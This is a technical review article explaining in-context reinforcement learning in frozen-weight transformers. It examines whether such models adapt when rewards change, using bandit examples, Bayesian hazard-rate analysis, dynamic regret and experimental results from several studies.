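# Do transformers that learn from context keep adapting when the environment changes?

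## Learning from context with frozen weights, and how evidence goes stale

A model does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a task by using the actions, observations and rewards in its input, with no change to its weights. The model is usually a transformer, a neural network that reads a sequence and computes, at each position, how much each earlier item should count towards the output. After training on many tasks, it performs poorly on an unfamiliar one at first, then improves as the record of its attempts grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2016 and credits the name to the DeepMind researchers who introduced algorithm distillation, one of the main training methods.

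A longer record normally helps because all of it describes the same task. If the task changes partway through, the frozen model has to act on a mixture of current and outdated evidence.

### Policies, rewards and bandits

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent observes, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Interaction is often divided into episodes, which end after a fixed number of steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The environment then returns to a starting state. Researchers usually model this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function.

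A bandit is the simplest case. There is only one state, and at every step the agent chooses one of several options, or "arms", with unknown rewards. In a Bernoulli bandit, arm $i$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it must divide its choices between arms that look good and arms it knows little about.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy by adjusting weights after new experience. A frozen policy cannot do so. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey from July 2026, write it as

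$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

the probability of action $a_t$ given the current observation $o_t$ and the context $C_t$. The context is the record of past interaction that the model reads when it chooses. It may hold every past step, only the latest ones, or a selection or summary. The stretch of interaction over which one context accumulates is a lifetime, and it can run across several episodes.

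A transformer does not learn from context just by reading a history. Run and Ding propose testing for this learning by pairing the same observation with two different contexts, then checking whether the action probabilities shift in the direction the contexts imply and whether the shift raises reward. A transformer that plays well but ignores its history fails this test.

### Three ways to train such a policy

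The oldest of the main methods trains the policy by reinforcement learning over many tasks. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which reads one step at a time and carries a summary of the past in a vector called the hidden state. The network played each randomly drawn task for a "trial" of several episodes. Its hidden state carried over between episodes and was cleared between trials. At each step the network received the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. Training maximised reward over the whole trial, so using an early episode to find out how the task works could lead to more reward later. The weights change slowly, once every several episodes according to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the hidden state adapts quickly in between. On Bernoulli bandits with 5 arms and 100 pulls, the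 trained network collected a total reward of 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a bandit with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the approximation.

Algorithm distillation replaces reward with imitation, and the thing it imitates is learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an existing reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks and saved every run in full, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

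$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step. The actions in these histories get better over time. To predict them well, the model has to infer from the context how good the behaviour is so far and what a slightly better policy would do next. This requires a context long enough to show progress: Laskin and colleagues found the first signs of learning when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning at two to four episodes. A comparison model that saw only expert behaviour mostly failed to improve with experience. The method is expensive, since it can take thousands of separate training runs to produce the histories, as *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out. It remains in use all the same: *Scalable In-Context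 Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) starts from the same objective.

A decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict the best action directly. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) sampled a task, a dataset $D$ of interactions with that task, and a query state, and trained the transformer to predict the best action $a^\star$ for that state. The loss is $-\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j)$, summed over growing portions $D_j$ of the dataset, so the model trains with both small and large amounts of evidence. The interactions in $D$ can be random or poor as long as the label is good. Lee and colleagues then deployed the model on new five-armed bandits, starting with an empty dataset and adding each pull to it. The model matched two standard bandit algorithms, upper confidence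 bound and Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore. They attribute this to the model approximating posterior sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis about the task in proportion to its probability given the data, and acting as if that hypothesis were true.

All three original designs keep the task fixed within each context. An RL² trial is by definition a series of episodes on one task, and each learning history in algorithm distillation and each dataset $D$ also comes from a single task. In Lee and colleagues' account, the posterior probability of a hypothesis about a fixed task is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of every observation in the dataset. The order of the observations doesn't affect this product, so a reward from the first pull carries as much weight as one from the latest. That is correct if the task never changes. Algorithm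 distillation does forget in one crude way at test time, because its context is a queue of the last $c$ steps that drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Age is the only criterion for dropping a step, and the model can still use everything left in the queue.

### What can change, how, and with what warning

A regime is a period during which the rewards and the effects of actions stay the same, and a change point is the step at which one regime replaces another. Run and Ding classify changes by what changes, the pattern over time, and how much of the change the agent can observe.

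Rewards can change while everything else stays the same, as when the goal moves to another corner of a maze or a user begins to prefer short answers to long ones. The effects of actions can change, as when a floor becomes slippery and the same push carries a robot further. The meaning of the action symbols can also change, so that the symbol that used to turn the robot left now turns it right. Each kind of change makes a different part of the context misleading. When the goal moves, the information about the maze's layout is still correct and only the old rewards mislead. If left and right are swapped, the goal is still in the same place, but every recorded route to it is wrong. Run and Ding also list changes in what the agent can observe and in the quality of the demonstrations it receives.

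An environment may change abruptly. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies bandits whose payoffs stay constant between unknown breakpoints, so the agent has to detect each break and discard the evidence from before it. Change can also be gradual. The agent then has to keep updating its estimates, because no single step separates useful evidence from stale evidence. An earlier regime may also return, which makes evidence that the agent was right to discard useful again. When changes occur at random, the hazard rate is the probability of a change at each step.

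Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, cover sudden shocks and slow drift with one measure. They take the largest change in any arm's expected reward at each step, add these up over the whole period, and limit the total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k \left|\mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k\right| \le V_T,$$

where $\mu_t^k$ is the expected reward of arm $k$ at step $t$. A single drop from 0.9 to 0.1 uses 0.8 of this budget, and so does a slide over 80 steps of 0.01 each.

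Whether an agent is warned of a change matters as much as the pattern of change. If a new instruction or a goal marker in the input signals the change, an agent that adapts has mainly shown that it can follow the signal. Without a signal, the agent has to infer the change from rewards and outcomes that no longer fit its earlier experience, and it sees these only by acting.

### A two-option example

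Suppose a bandit has two options. Option A pays 1 with probability 0.9 for the first 100 pulls and with probability 0.1 after that. Option B always pays 1 with probability 0.5, and for simplicity the agent knows this rate from the start. The agent chooses A on each of the first 100 pulls and records 90 successes. It is not told that A's rate then drops. In Run and Ding's scheme, this drop is an abrupt change in reward that the agent can only partly observe.

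A is better than B by 0.4 per pull before the change and worse by 0.4 after it. At the change point, the context contains a hundred pulls that favour A and none that count against B.

This case is easy in one respect, because the option that changes is the one the agent is pulling, so the failures enter its context at once. If B had risen to 0.95 while the agent kept pulling A, no reward in its context would have shown the change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that low reward noise makes estimation easier but does not remove the need to monitor options that may improve unobserved. The agent would face the same difficulty if it moved to B and A later recovered.

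### Stale evidence

It would be natural to call evidence stale when it is old. Run and Ding define the validity of a piece of context by its effect on decisions instead. For an item $c_i$ in the context $C_t$, their marginal value comes, in a shortened notation, to

$$\nu_t(c_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(C_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(C_t \text{ without } c_i)\big].$$

Here $Q_t(C)$ is the value, counted from step $t$ on under the present regime, of the action the model chooses after reading context $C$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the current state and the randomness in the choice. In the first term the model reads the whole context, and in the second it reads everything except $c_i$. A positive difference means that the item improves the decision, a negative one means that it makes the decision worse, and a value near zero means that it makes no difference. Stale evidence is context that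 was correct under an earlier regime but now makes the decision worse. In their words, "old context is not invalid merely because it is old". Recent context can also be stale. At the change point, the last success on A before the drop is only one pull old, but it is already misleading.

The 90 successes help during the first 100 pulls because they keep the agent on A, the better option. After A's success rate drops, they do harm if they keep the agent there. If the rate later returned to 0.9, they would help again, and an agent that had discarded them would have to learn the same thing a second time.

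Applying the formula to one item at a time can miss the harm. Suppose the agent has pulled A ten more times since the drop, with one success and nine failures, and chooses by comparing A's average so far with B's 0.5. A's average is 91 successes in 110 pulls, or 0.827. Removing any one of the 90 old successes lowers it only to 0.826, so the agent still chooses A and the marginal value of that success is zero. Removing the first hundred pulls together lowers the average to 0.1, and the agent switches to B. A sensible use of the definition therefore has to compare blocks of context as well as single items, because redundant evidence can be harmful as a block even when removing any one item makes no difference.

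Forgetting means giving old evidence less influence on action, or none, without changing weights. Even when forgetting is correct, it makes estimates noisier because they rest on fewer observations. Keeping more observations reduces the noise but may bias the estimate, because some of them predate a change. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. In the example, 100 pulls at a true rate of 0.9 give an estimate with a standard error of 0.03. If an agent keeps only the last ten pulls, the standard error rises to about 0.095. The agent would react sooner to the drop, but an unlucky run in the stable period would also be more likely to mislead it.

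### Dynamic regret

Measuring the cost of stale evidence requires a standard that moves with the environment. Dynamic regret is the total reward lost against a comparator that always plays the best policy for the current regime. Run and Ding's formula adds up the loss step by step:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\mathrm{dyn}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( V_t^{\text{best}} - V_t^{\text{agent}} \big),$$

where $V_t^{\text{best}}$ is the expected reward, from the state at step $t$, under the best policy for the regime at that step, and $V_t^{\text{agent}}$ is the expected reward under the frozen policy. For a bandit it reduces to the gap between the best option's payoff rate and the chosen option's, added up over all pulls.

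An older standard compares the agent with the best single option in hindsight, which can be badly misleading in cases like the example. Over 200 pulls, 100 on each side of the change, always pulling A gives an expected total reward of 90 + 10 = 100, and always pulling B also gives 100. An agent that stays with A therefore has no regret by this standard. The moving comparator, which pulls A before the change and B after it, has an expected total reward of 90 + 50 = 140. The dynamic regret of staying with A is therefore 40, all of it from after the change.

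No agent can bring dynamic regret to zero when it has to discover the changes for itself. In a stable bandit, the best algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls $T$. Garivier and Moulines prove that with breakpoints, no policy can do better than order $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that a policy that achieves the logarithmic rate in the stable case cannot get below order $T/\log T$ once there are breakpoints, because it almost stops trying the options that look inferior and can take a very long time to notice that one of them has improved. Excellent performance in a fixed environment can therefore be a weakness in a changing one, and a frozen policy whose training rewarded efficient learning of stable tasks may have this weakness.

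Dynamic regret is a single total over the whole lifetime, so the same value can come from a slow recovery after one change or from small losses throughout. Researchers therefore also measure recovery time, the number of steps until performance returns to a specified fraction of the best possible.

### Two neighbouring questions

Adaptation by weight updates is a different subject. Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning as their tasks change, often by adjusting their parameters. Such an agent might handle the drop in A very well, but that would not show whether a model can handle it from context alone. Run and Ding exclude fine-tuning during deployment from their definition for this reason.

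Generalisation to new but stable tasks is easy to confuse with adaptation to change, because papers often report it as evidence of adaptability. Laskin and colleagues trained a model on ten-armed bandits in which the reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time, then tested it on bandits in which the reward lay under even-numbered arms equally often. The model learned the new bandits nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, even though its training favoured the wrong arms. But each test began with an empty context and kept one task throughout, so all the evidence the model read was true of the current task. A test that clears the context when the task changes has the same limitation. For Run and Ding, the central difficulty arises when the context contains evidence from both the old and the new regime and the model has to act on both.

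The running example is of that kind, and there are two positions on what a trained transformer will do with it. One is that a transformer can learn to discard outdated context and will therefore switch to B as the failures on A accumulate. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) supports this position with a proof and experiments. The other position, which draws on the failures that Run and Ding catalogue, is that the model will keep choosing A, because the old successes far outnumber the new failures and such successes were never misleading in its training.

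## The case that a trained model will notice the change

The argument that a frozen model will switch to B starts from its training. A model with memory that learns to predict well across many tasks ends up close to the Bayesian predictor, which is the best possible one for those tasks. If the tasks sometimes change partway through, the Bayesian predictor gives less weight to evidence from before a likely change. A model that approximates it will do the same, even though nobody programmed it to forget.

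### From low prediction error to Bayesian prediction

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the first step of the argument. Training draws a task $\tau$ with probability $w(\tau)$, generates a sequence from it and shows the model one item at a time. Before each item, the model assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The log loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

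The model never sees which task produced a sequence. From its side, the training data follow a mixture of all the tasks:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\, P(x_{1:n} \mid \tau).$$

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, state the consequence compactly. For any predictor $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log \rho(x_{1:n})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[-\log \xi(x_{1:n})\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) \ge 0.$$

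The left side is the extra loss from using $\rho$ in place of the mixture. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The mixture is therefore the unique best predictor on average, and training that lowers the loss moves the model towards it.

A mixture sounds like a fixed average, but it adapts once it is conditioned on the items so far:

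$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t}).$$

In the combined prediction, each task's prediction counts in proportion to that task's posterior probability, which every new item updates. A network that reaches the minimum loss makes these combined predictions with its weights fixed. It need not carry out the Bayesian calculation explicitly, because training has in effect computed the answers in advance. Ortega and colleagues call this amortisation.

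The derivation doesn't require a task to stay the same. Genewein and colleagues count a whole schedule as one task, so "A succeeds with probability 0.9 for 100 pulls and 0.1 after that" is one task, and the same drop a pull later is another. Under each schedule, the pulls before the change give no information about the rate after it. As failures accumulate, schedules with a recent change gain posterior probability, and the average moves towards predictions that don't depend on the old successes. A Bayesian predictor can therefore discount old observations while still conditioning on all of them. The order of the observations now matters a great deal, although it made no difference when the task was fixed.

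### How many failures it takes

The running example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a learner knows that A pays either 0.9 ("good") or 0.1 ("bad"), and that it switches from one to the other with probability 0.01 before each pull. This is the hazard rate $h$. Let $O$ be the odds, after the latest pull, that A is good. The next pull changes them to

$$O' = L \cdot \frac{(1-h)\,O + h}{h\,O + (1-h)}.$$

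The fraction allows for a possible switch since the last pull. The factor $L$ is 9 after a success, because a success is nine times as likely when A is good, and 1/9 after a failure.

| Latest outcomes on A | Odds that A is good | Chance that the next pull of A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Long run of successes | about 800 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Then one failure | about 10 to 1 | 0.82 |
| Then a second | about even | just under 0.50 |
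| Then a third | about 1 to 9 | 0.19 |

The odds level off at about 792 to 1 however long the run of successes lasts, because the one per cent chance of a switch limits how confident the learner can be before any pull. A learner that starts from even odds reaches about 780 to 1 after only five successes, so further successes add almost nothing to its confidence. A single failure, which happens on a tenth of pulls even when A is good, still leaves A looking much better than B. After a second failure in a row, A's expected payoff falls just below B's 0.5.

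Once A's success rate has dropped to 0.1, it takes 2.3 pulls on average to see two failures in a row. A learner that switches to B after those two failures loses about 1 unit of reward because of the change, compared with 40 for an agent that stays with A for the remaining hundred pulls.

People who take the opposite position have in mind a learner with $h$ set to zero. It uses the same two rates but assigns zero probability to a switch, so each success multiplies the odds by 9 and each failure divides them by 9, without limit. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the odds are $9^{80}$ to 1, or about $10^{76}$ to 1. After the drop, failures must outnumber successes by 80 to bring the odds back to even, which takes about 100 pulls at a success rate of 0.1. Both learners apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same record and differ only in their assumption about change, which a trained network has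 to learn from its training data.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

The network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictor, which requires at least some memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model without memory cannot in general approximate the mixture. How much memory the network needs depends on the tasks. In the running example, it only has to remember one number, the odds. Ortega and colleagues point out that in the worst case it has to distinguish every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

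Training must also find this solution. Ortega and colleagues assume that it reaches the minimum of the loss and call this "a very strong assumption". Even then, they expect the network to match the solution closely only on the most probable sequences. If changes are rare in training, the sequences that contain one contribute little to the average loss, so a network could handle them badly and still look well trained.

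Finally, the test data must resemble the training data. The network is optimal only on average over the training distribution, and Ortega and colleagues warn that its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, especially sequences longer than those in training, depends on how it happens to generalise. Exact Bayesian inference does not solve this problem. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. They have no separate response to finding that their assumptions are wrong. The learner with a hazard rate of zero is an extreme case, since it must treat every failure after the drop as bad luck.

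The claim that a network "approximates the Bayesian predictor" is also somewhat imprecise. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Four different predictors fit their behaviour, depending on the variety of the training tasks and the stage of training. All four are forms of Bayesian inference, but they differ in their prior and in whether they use the frequencies of single symbols or of adjacent pairs. The second difference could determine whether a model detects a change point, because a predictor that used only the total count of successes in its context could not tell a recent run of failures from the same failures scattered over the record.

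### Networks trained on sequences that change

Genewein and colleagues tested whether ordinary training satisfies the first two conditions when the data contain hidden changes. Their sequences were strings of 0s and 1s, cut into segments. Each segment had its own fixed probability of producing a 1, drawn from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. The networks saw only the symbols and had to give the probability of the next one. This is close to watching option A in the running example, except that the rate can take any value and change several times.

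They used four rules for placing the switches:

- With regular periodic switching, every segment had the same length.
- With random uniform switching, segment lengths were drawn uniformly between 1 and the length of the sequence.
- Under the PTW prior, named after an algorithm called Partition Tree Weighting, a switch falls at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half. If it does, each half can have a switch at its own midpoint with the same probability, and so on down. For sequences of 256 symbols this gives four switches on average.
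- Under the LIN prior, named after an algorithm that the computer scientist Frans Willems published in 1996, the chance of a switch is ½ at the first step of a segment, ¼ at the second and 1/6 at the third, and it keeps falling as the segment grows older.

The last two rules are useful because each has an exact Bayesian predictor that runs in reasonable time. The PTW algorithm averages over the segmentations its prior allows, and the LIN algorithm averages over all possible segmentations. Both predict within a segment using the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which gives the probability of a 1 after $c$ ones in $n$ symbols as $(c+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. Genewein and colleagues added a "KT Oracle", which is given the switch locations and resets its counts at each one. It shows how well a predictor could do if it detected every switch instantly.

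The experiment compared five kinds of network. Two were recurrent networks, a plain one and an LSTM, which has gates that control what its hidden state keeps. Two more added an external stack to these networks as memory. The fifth was a transformer with 16 layers that could attend to the whole sequence. Each was trained from ten random starting points and tested on 10,000 sequences of 256 symbols. The score was cumulative regret, here meaning the extra log loss compared with a predictor that is always given the current segment's true probability.

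When the test sequences followed the training rule, the networks came very close to the exact algorithms. Under the LIN prior, every network matched the LIN algorithm almost exactly from every starting point. Under the PTW prior, the best run of each architecture was near-optimal, though the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error and some architectures trained less reliably than others. With regular switching, the networks performed as well as the KT Oracle. This last result is weaker evidence that the networks detect changes, because the switches always came at the same positions and the networks could learn those positions.

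These results strongly support the argument on its own terms. Genewein and colleagues compared the networks with the best achievable predictions, which is a much harder test than showing that they improve after a switch. Short strings of 0s and 1s also make switches hard to detect, since a single symbol provides little evidence about whether the rate has changed.

Tests outside the training distribution show how much the networks depend on the rule they were trained on. Networks trained under the LIN prior and tested with random uniform switching performed much like the LIN algorithm itself. Those trained under the PTW prior were slightly more robust than the PTW algorithm, but the better a network had fitted that prior, the less robust it was.

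Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on 256 symbols under the PTW prior and ran them on up to 4,096. All of them got worse relative to the PTW algorithm, though the LSTM, with or without a stack, degraded least. In one sequence of 512 symbols without any switch, the LSTM lost the most accuracy around step 128, the midpoint of its training sequences, because a switch had been most likely there during training. On the same sequence, the transformer appeared to predict poorly from step 256 onwards, where its training length ended. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose context grows over a long lifetime, because the difficulty can begin before any change has occurred.

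*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on transformers. The study's models, built like GPT-2, read 30 pairs of an input vector and a number. A hidden linear rule connected each input to its number, and a second rule replaced it at a random point between the 10th and 20th pair. The study compared the models with Bayesian model averaging, which fits a prediction for each possible change point and weights it by that change point's posterior probability. A transformer given only the range of possible change points tracked this method closely, averaged over 5,000 test sequences with the change at pair 12. A transformer that wasn't given the range recovered at a similar pace, since the range never varied in training and the model could learn it. A second experiment, in which the models predicted the path of a linear dynamical system,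 gave similar results.

At the change, the errors of the models that were not told its exact timing rose to almost ten times their usual baseline, and the models needed several more observations to detect the shift. A model told of the change one step late recovered as soon as it was told. The uninformed models also predicted somewhat less accurately before the change, because they had to hedge against a change that might already have happened. Bayesian averaging shows the same delay and loss of accuracy, so neither is evidence against the claim that the models approximate it. But "noticing" a change cannot mean adapting to it immediately, since even an optimal learner keeps using the old rule for a while.

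In another of these experiments, the new rule was nearly the opposite of the old one, so a good estimate of the first gave a good guess at the second. A transformer given the change point matched a Bayesian baseline that used this relationship. A suitably trained model can therefore use old evidence that bears on the new rule instead of discarding it.

Dudley and colleagues also prove that suitable transformer weights exist, but they do not show that training will find them. Each sequence in their experiments contained a single change, and the models only made predictions.

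### Learning how often the world changes

The calculation for option A assumed that the learner knew the hazard rate. A learner that has to estimate it should react faster when changes have been frequent. With a hazard rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the odds that A is good would level off near 72 to 1, and one failure would bring them below even.

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and co-authors, 2018) reports this kind of adjustment in a network that chooses actions. The paper proposes a theory of how the brain learns from reward and simulates an earlier experiment with human participants. The task was a two-armed bandit that alternated between stable periods and volatile ones, in which the payoff probabilities fluctuated. People had used a higher learning rate in the volatile periods, meaning that each new outcome moved their estimates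 further. A Bayesian model that tracks volatility does the same.

The network was an LSTM, which is recurrent, not a transformer. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on episodes with shifting volatility, then fixed its weights. In the test it too learned faster in volatile periods. About 37 per cent of its units tracked the volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the measured learning rate fell, which is good evidence that the network used this information and didn't merely record it. The learning rates in its behaviour were also orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights, so the fast adaptation came from the hidden state.

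Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the running example, because the network chose its own actions and received rewards. Its task was easier in one way, because the two payoff probabilities always added up to 1. A failure on one arm was therefore also evidence for the other, so the network could track both arms by pulling either.

### What prediction leaves open about action

A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so if it is wrong about a change, it will correct itself from the symbols that follow. But the evidence an agent gets depends on its choices, and a mistaken choice can prevent it from getting the evidence it needs to correct the mistake.

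The learner with the hazard rate of 0.01 makes predictions that are exactly right for its assumptions, but it can still act badly. Suppose it always pulls the option with the higher expected payoff. Two failures in a row send it to B, and over a hundred pulls at a rate of 0.9 there is a 60 per cent chance of at least one such pair, so it will probably leave A while A is still good. While it pulls B, it learns nothing about A. Its estimate of the chance that A is good drifts back towards one half, since A may have switched in the meantime, but never reaches it, so the learner never pulls A again. This permanent trap depends on B's rate being exactly halfway between A's two rates. With B at 0.4, the learner would leave after a third failure and return, but only after nearly sixty pulls without checking A.

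A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the trap because it values a pull for what it may reveal as well as for its immediate reward. Ortega and colleagues consider such a policy "far more challenging" to learn than one that imitates experts. A predictor's training data contain the correct next symbol at every step, but an agent's data don't contain the best action under uncertainty, so the agent has to improve its policy while learning from the experience that policy generates.

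*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can succeed in simple cases. LSTMs trained by reinforcement learning on two-armed bandits earned almost the same rewards as the Bayes-optimal policy. However, each episode lasted 20 steps, and the payoff rates stayed fixed throughout.

The Bayesian argument leads to a different policy for a decision-pretrained transformer. Trained on the best actions in tasks with change points, the model should choose A with the probability that A is currently the better option, which is posterior sampling applied to a changing task. It would pull A about half the time after two failures, and about once every dozen pulls if A stayed bad. It would avoid the trap of never retrying A, but would sometimes pull the worse option. A model trained by algorithm distillation should copy its source algorithm,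 including any slowness to respond to change.

Imitation poses a further difficulty because an agent's context depends partly on its own earlier choices, whereas the outcomes in a predictor's context come from the environment alone. If another policy generated the training histories, a small difference in behaviour can lead the agent to histories that were rare in training, where the Bayesian argument's guarantees are weakest. Ortega and colleagues avoid this in their scheme for imitating experts by having the agent choose the actions during training while the expert supplies only the labels. Chen and colleagues address acting in a changing environment more directly, with a bound on a transformer's dynamic regret.

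## The case that it will keep acting on old evidence

Three mechanisms could keep a model with frozen weights acting on old evidence. A learner that treats the task as fixed gives old successes as much weight as new failures. A model trained by imitation may repeat whatever last worked. And an agent that has stopped choosing an option collects no evidence that the option has improved. The remedies differ because the cause can lie in the network's architecture, its training or the task.

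### Averaging over a task that no longer exists

Suppose a learner believes that option A has a single success rate that never changes, and considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely before the first pull. After $s$ successes in $N$ pulls, its estimate of the rate is $(s+1)/(N+2)$. At the change point in the running example it has seen 90 successes in 100 pulls, so its estimate is 91/102, or 0.89. From then on A succeeds on a tenth of pulls. After $n$ more pulls the estimate is, on average,

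$$\hat p_A(n) = \frac{91 + 0.1n}{102 + n}.$$

The estimate of A's rate falls to 0.82 after 10 pulls and 0.63 after 50, and it reaches B's rate of 0.5 only after 100. An agent that always chooses the option with the higher estimate therefore keeps pulling A for about 100 pulls, give or take seven or eight, and loses about 40 units of reward. The learner with a hazard rate of zero in the previous section needed the same number of pulls, although it was given both possible rates in advance.

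The delay grows in proportion to the earlier history. Let the agent pull A $m$ times at rate $p$ before the change, let A's rate then fall to $q$, and let B pay at rate $b$. If $m$ is large enough for the prior not to matter, the estimate falls to $b$ after

$$n \approx m\,\frac{p-b}{b-q}$$

further pulls. In the example both gaps are 0.4, so the delay equals the history: a thousand good pulls lead to about a thousand bad ones and a loss of 400. If B paid only 0.3, the delay would be three times as long as the history. The more experience such an agent has with A, the slower it is to leave.

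Adding some randomness to the choice doesn't help much. A posterior sampler draws a rate for A from its posterior distribution and pulls A if the draw is above 0.5. After 50 pulls at the new rate, with 95 successes and 55 failures in total, its chance of choosing B is below one in a thousand. After 80 pulls, that chance is about 12 per cent.

This concern applies directly to decision-pretrained transformers. Lee and colleagues proved that these models choose actions with the same probabilities as posterior sampling that uses the distribution of training tasks as its prior. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and that the actions in each training dataset depend only on earlier steps in that dataset. Their training tasks were all fixed, so an ideally trained model would behave like the sampler above.

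Real models depart from this ideal even on fixed tasks. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) sorted the steps in each context by reward, lowest first, and compared the model's action probabilities before and after sorting. A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed task would give the same probabilities both times, but the trained models' probabilities changed in all three kinds of bandit and at every context length tested. In a Bernoulli bandit, this sorting puts every failure before every success, so all the arms appear to have improved.

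The tests don't show that these models already favour recent evidence. Each used 5,000 contexts, enough to detect a very small systematic difference, and the p-values don't indicate the size or direction of that difference. Sensitivity to order also explained only part of the departure. When Chen, Du and colleagues rebuilt the network so that it could not use the order of its inputs, sorting no longer had any effect, but the model still failed a test in which they replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average.

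The researchers also tested a second property of Bayesian learners. If such a learner uses its own predictions to simulate further interaction, its action probabilities should not change on average. The researchers gave two variants of the model an extra output for predicting rewards so they could generate their own continuations. One variant failed every test, and the other failed all but two. Yet the variant that passed two tests earned about as much as Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits, where rewards vary around each arm's average. Good performance on fixed bandits is therefore weak evidence about how a model weighs its context, and it doesn't show what the model would do with 90 old successes after a change.

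The best reply to the averaging argument is that the assumption of a fixed task comes from the training data. The Bayesian learner with a hazard rate of 0.01 needed only two failures in a row to leave A, and the networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on switching sequences came close to that kind of inference. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi also test transformers on bandits whose rewards rise and fall during a run. If so, a model trained on enough changes will learn not to average across them.

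The reply works for an ordinary transformer, which has access to the order of its context, but not for the network that Chen, Du and colleagues built, which ignores order. Their network gives the same output for a hundred successes followed by a hundred failures as for a hundred failures followed by a hundred successes. Its architecture would therefore prevent it from learning to discount old evidence, whatever the training data, unless each step carried a time stamp.

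### Repeating what last worked

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer on histories in which an agent gets steadily better at one task. None of these histories shows the task changing after the agent has mastered it, so a model trained to continue them may keep repeating the mastered behaviour after it stops earning reward.

The experiments of Laskin and colleagues are the natural place to look for signs that a transformer keeps acting on old evidence, but they can be read in two very different ways. Their simplest navigation environment, Dark Room, is a 9 by 9 grid. The agent observes only its own coordinates, starts each 20-step episode in the centre, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches an invisible goal cell. Tasks differ only in the position of the goal, so there are 81 of them. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door,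 the agent starts at a random position and has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, whose positions can be combined in 6,561 ways. The fourth environment, Watermaze, is a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform, and the agent observes it as a stream of images.

Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the grids, from an algorithm that runs 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and 4,000 for Watermaze, from another algorithm that runs 16. They then gave the trained transformer an empty context and ran it on one fixed task for 1,000 episodes in the grids or 160 in Watermaze. In the grids it matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13 per cent. It also needed less experience than the algorithms it imitated, although they eventually reached slightly higher scores. When the context was filled with the record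 of a half-trained policy, the model kept improving on that policy until it was nearly optimal. A model trained only on expert behaviour stayed at about the level of the policy it was given.

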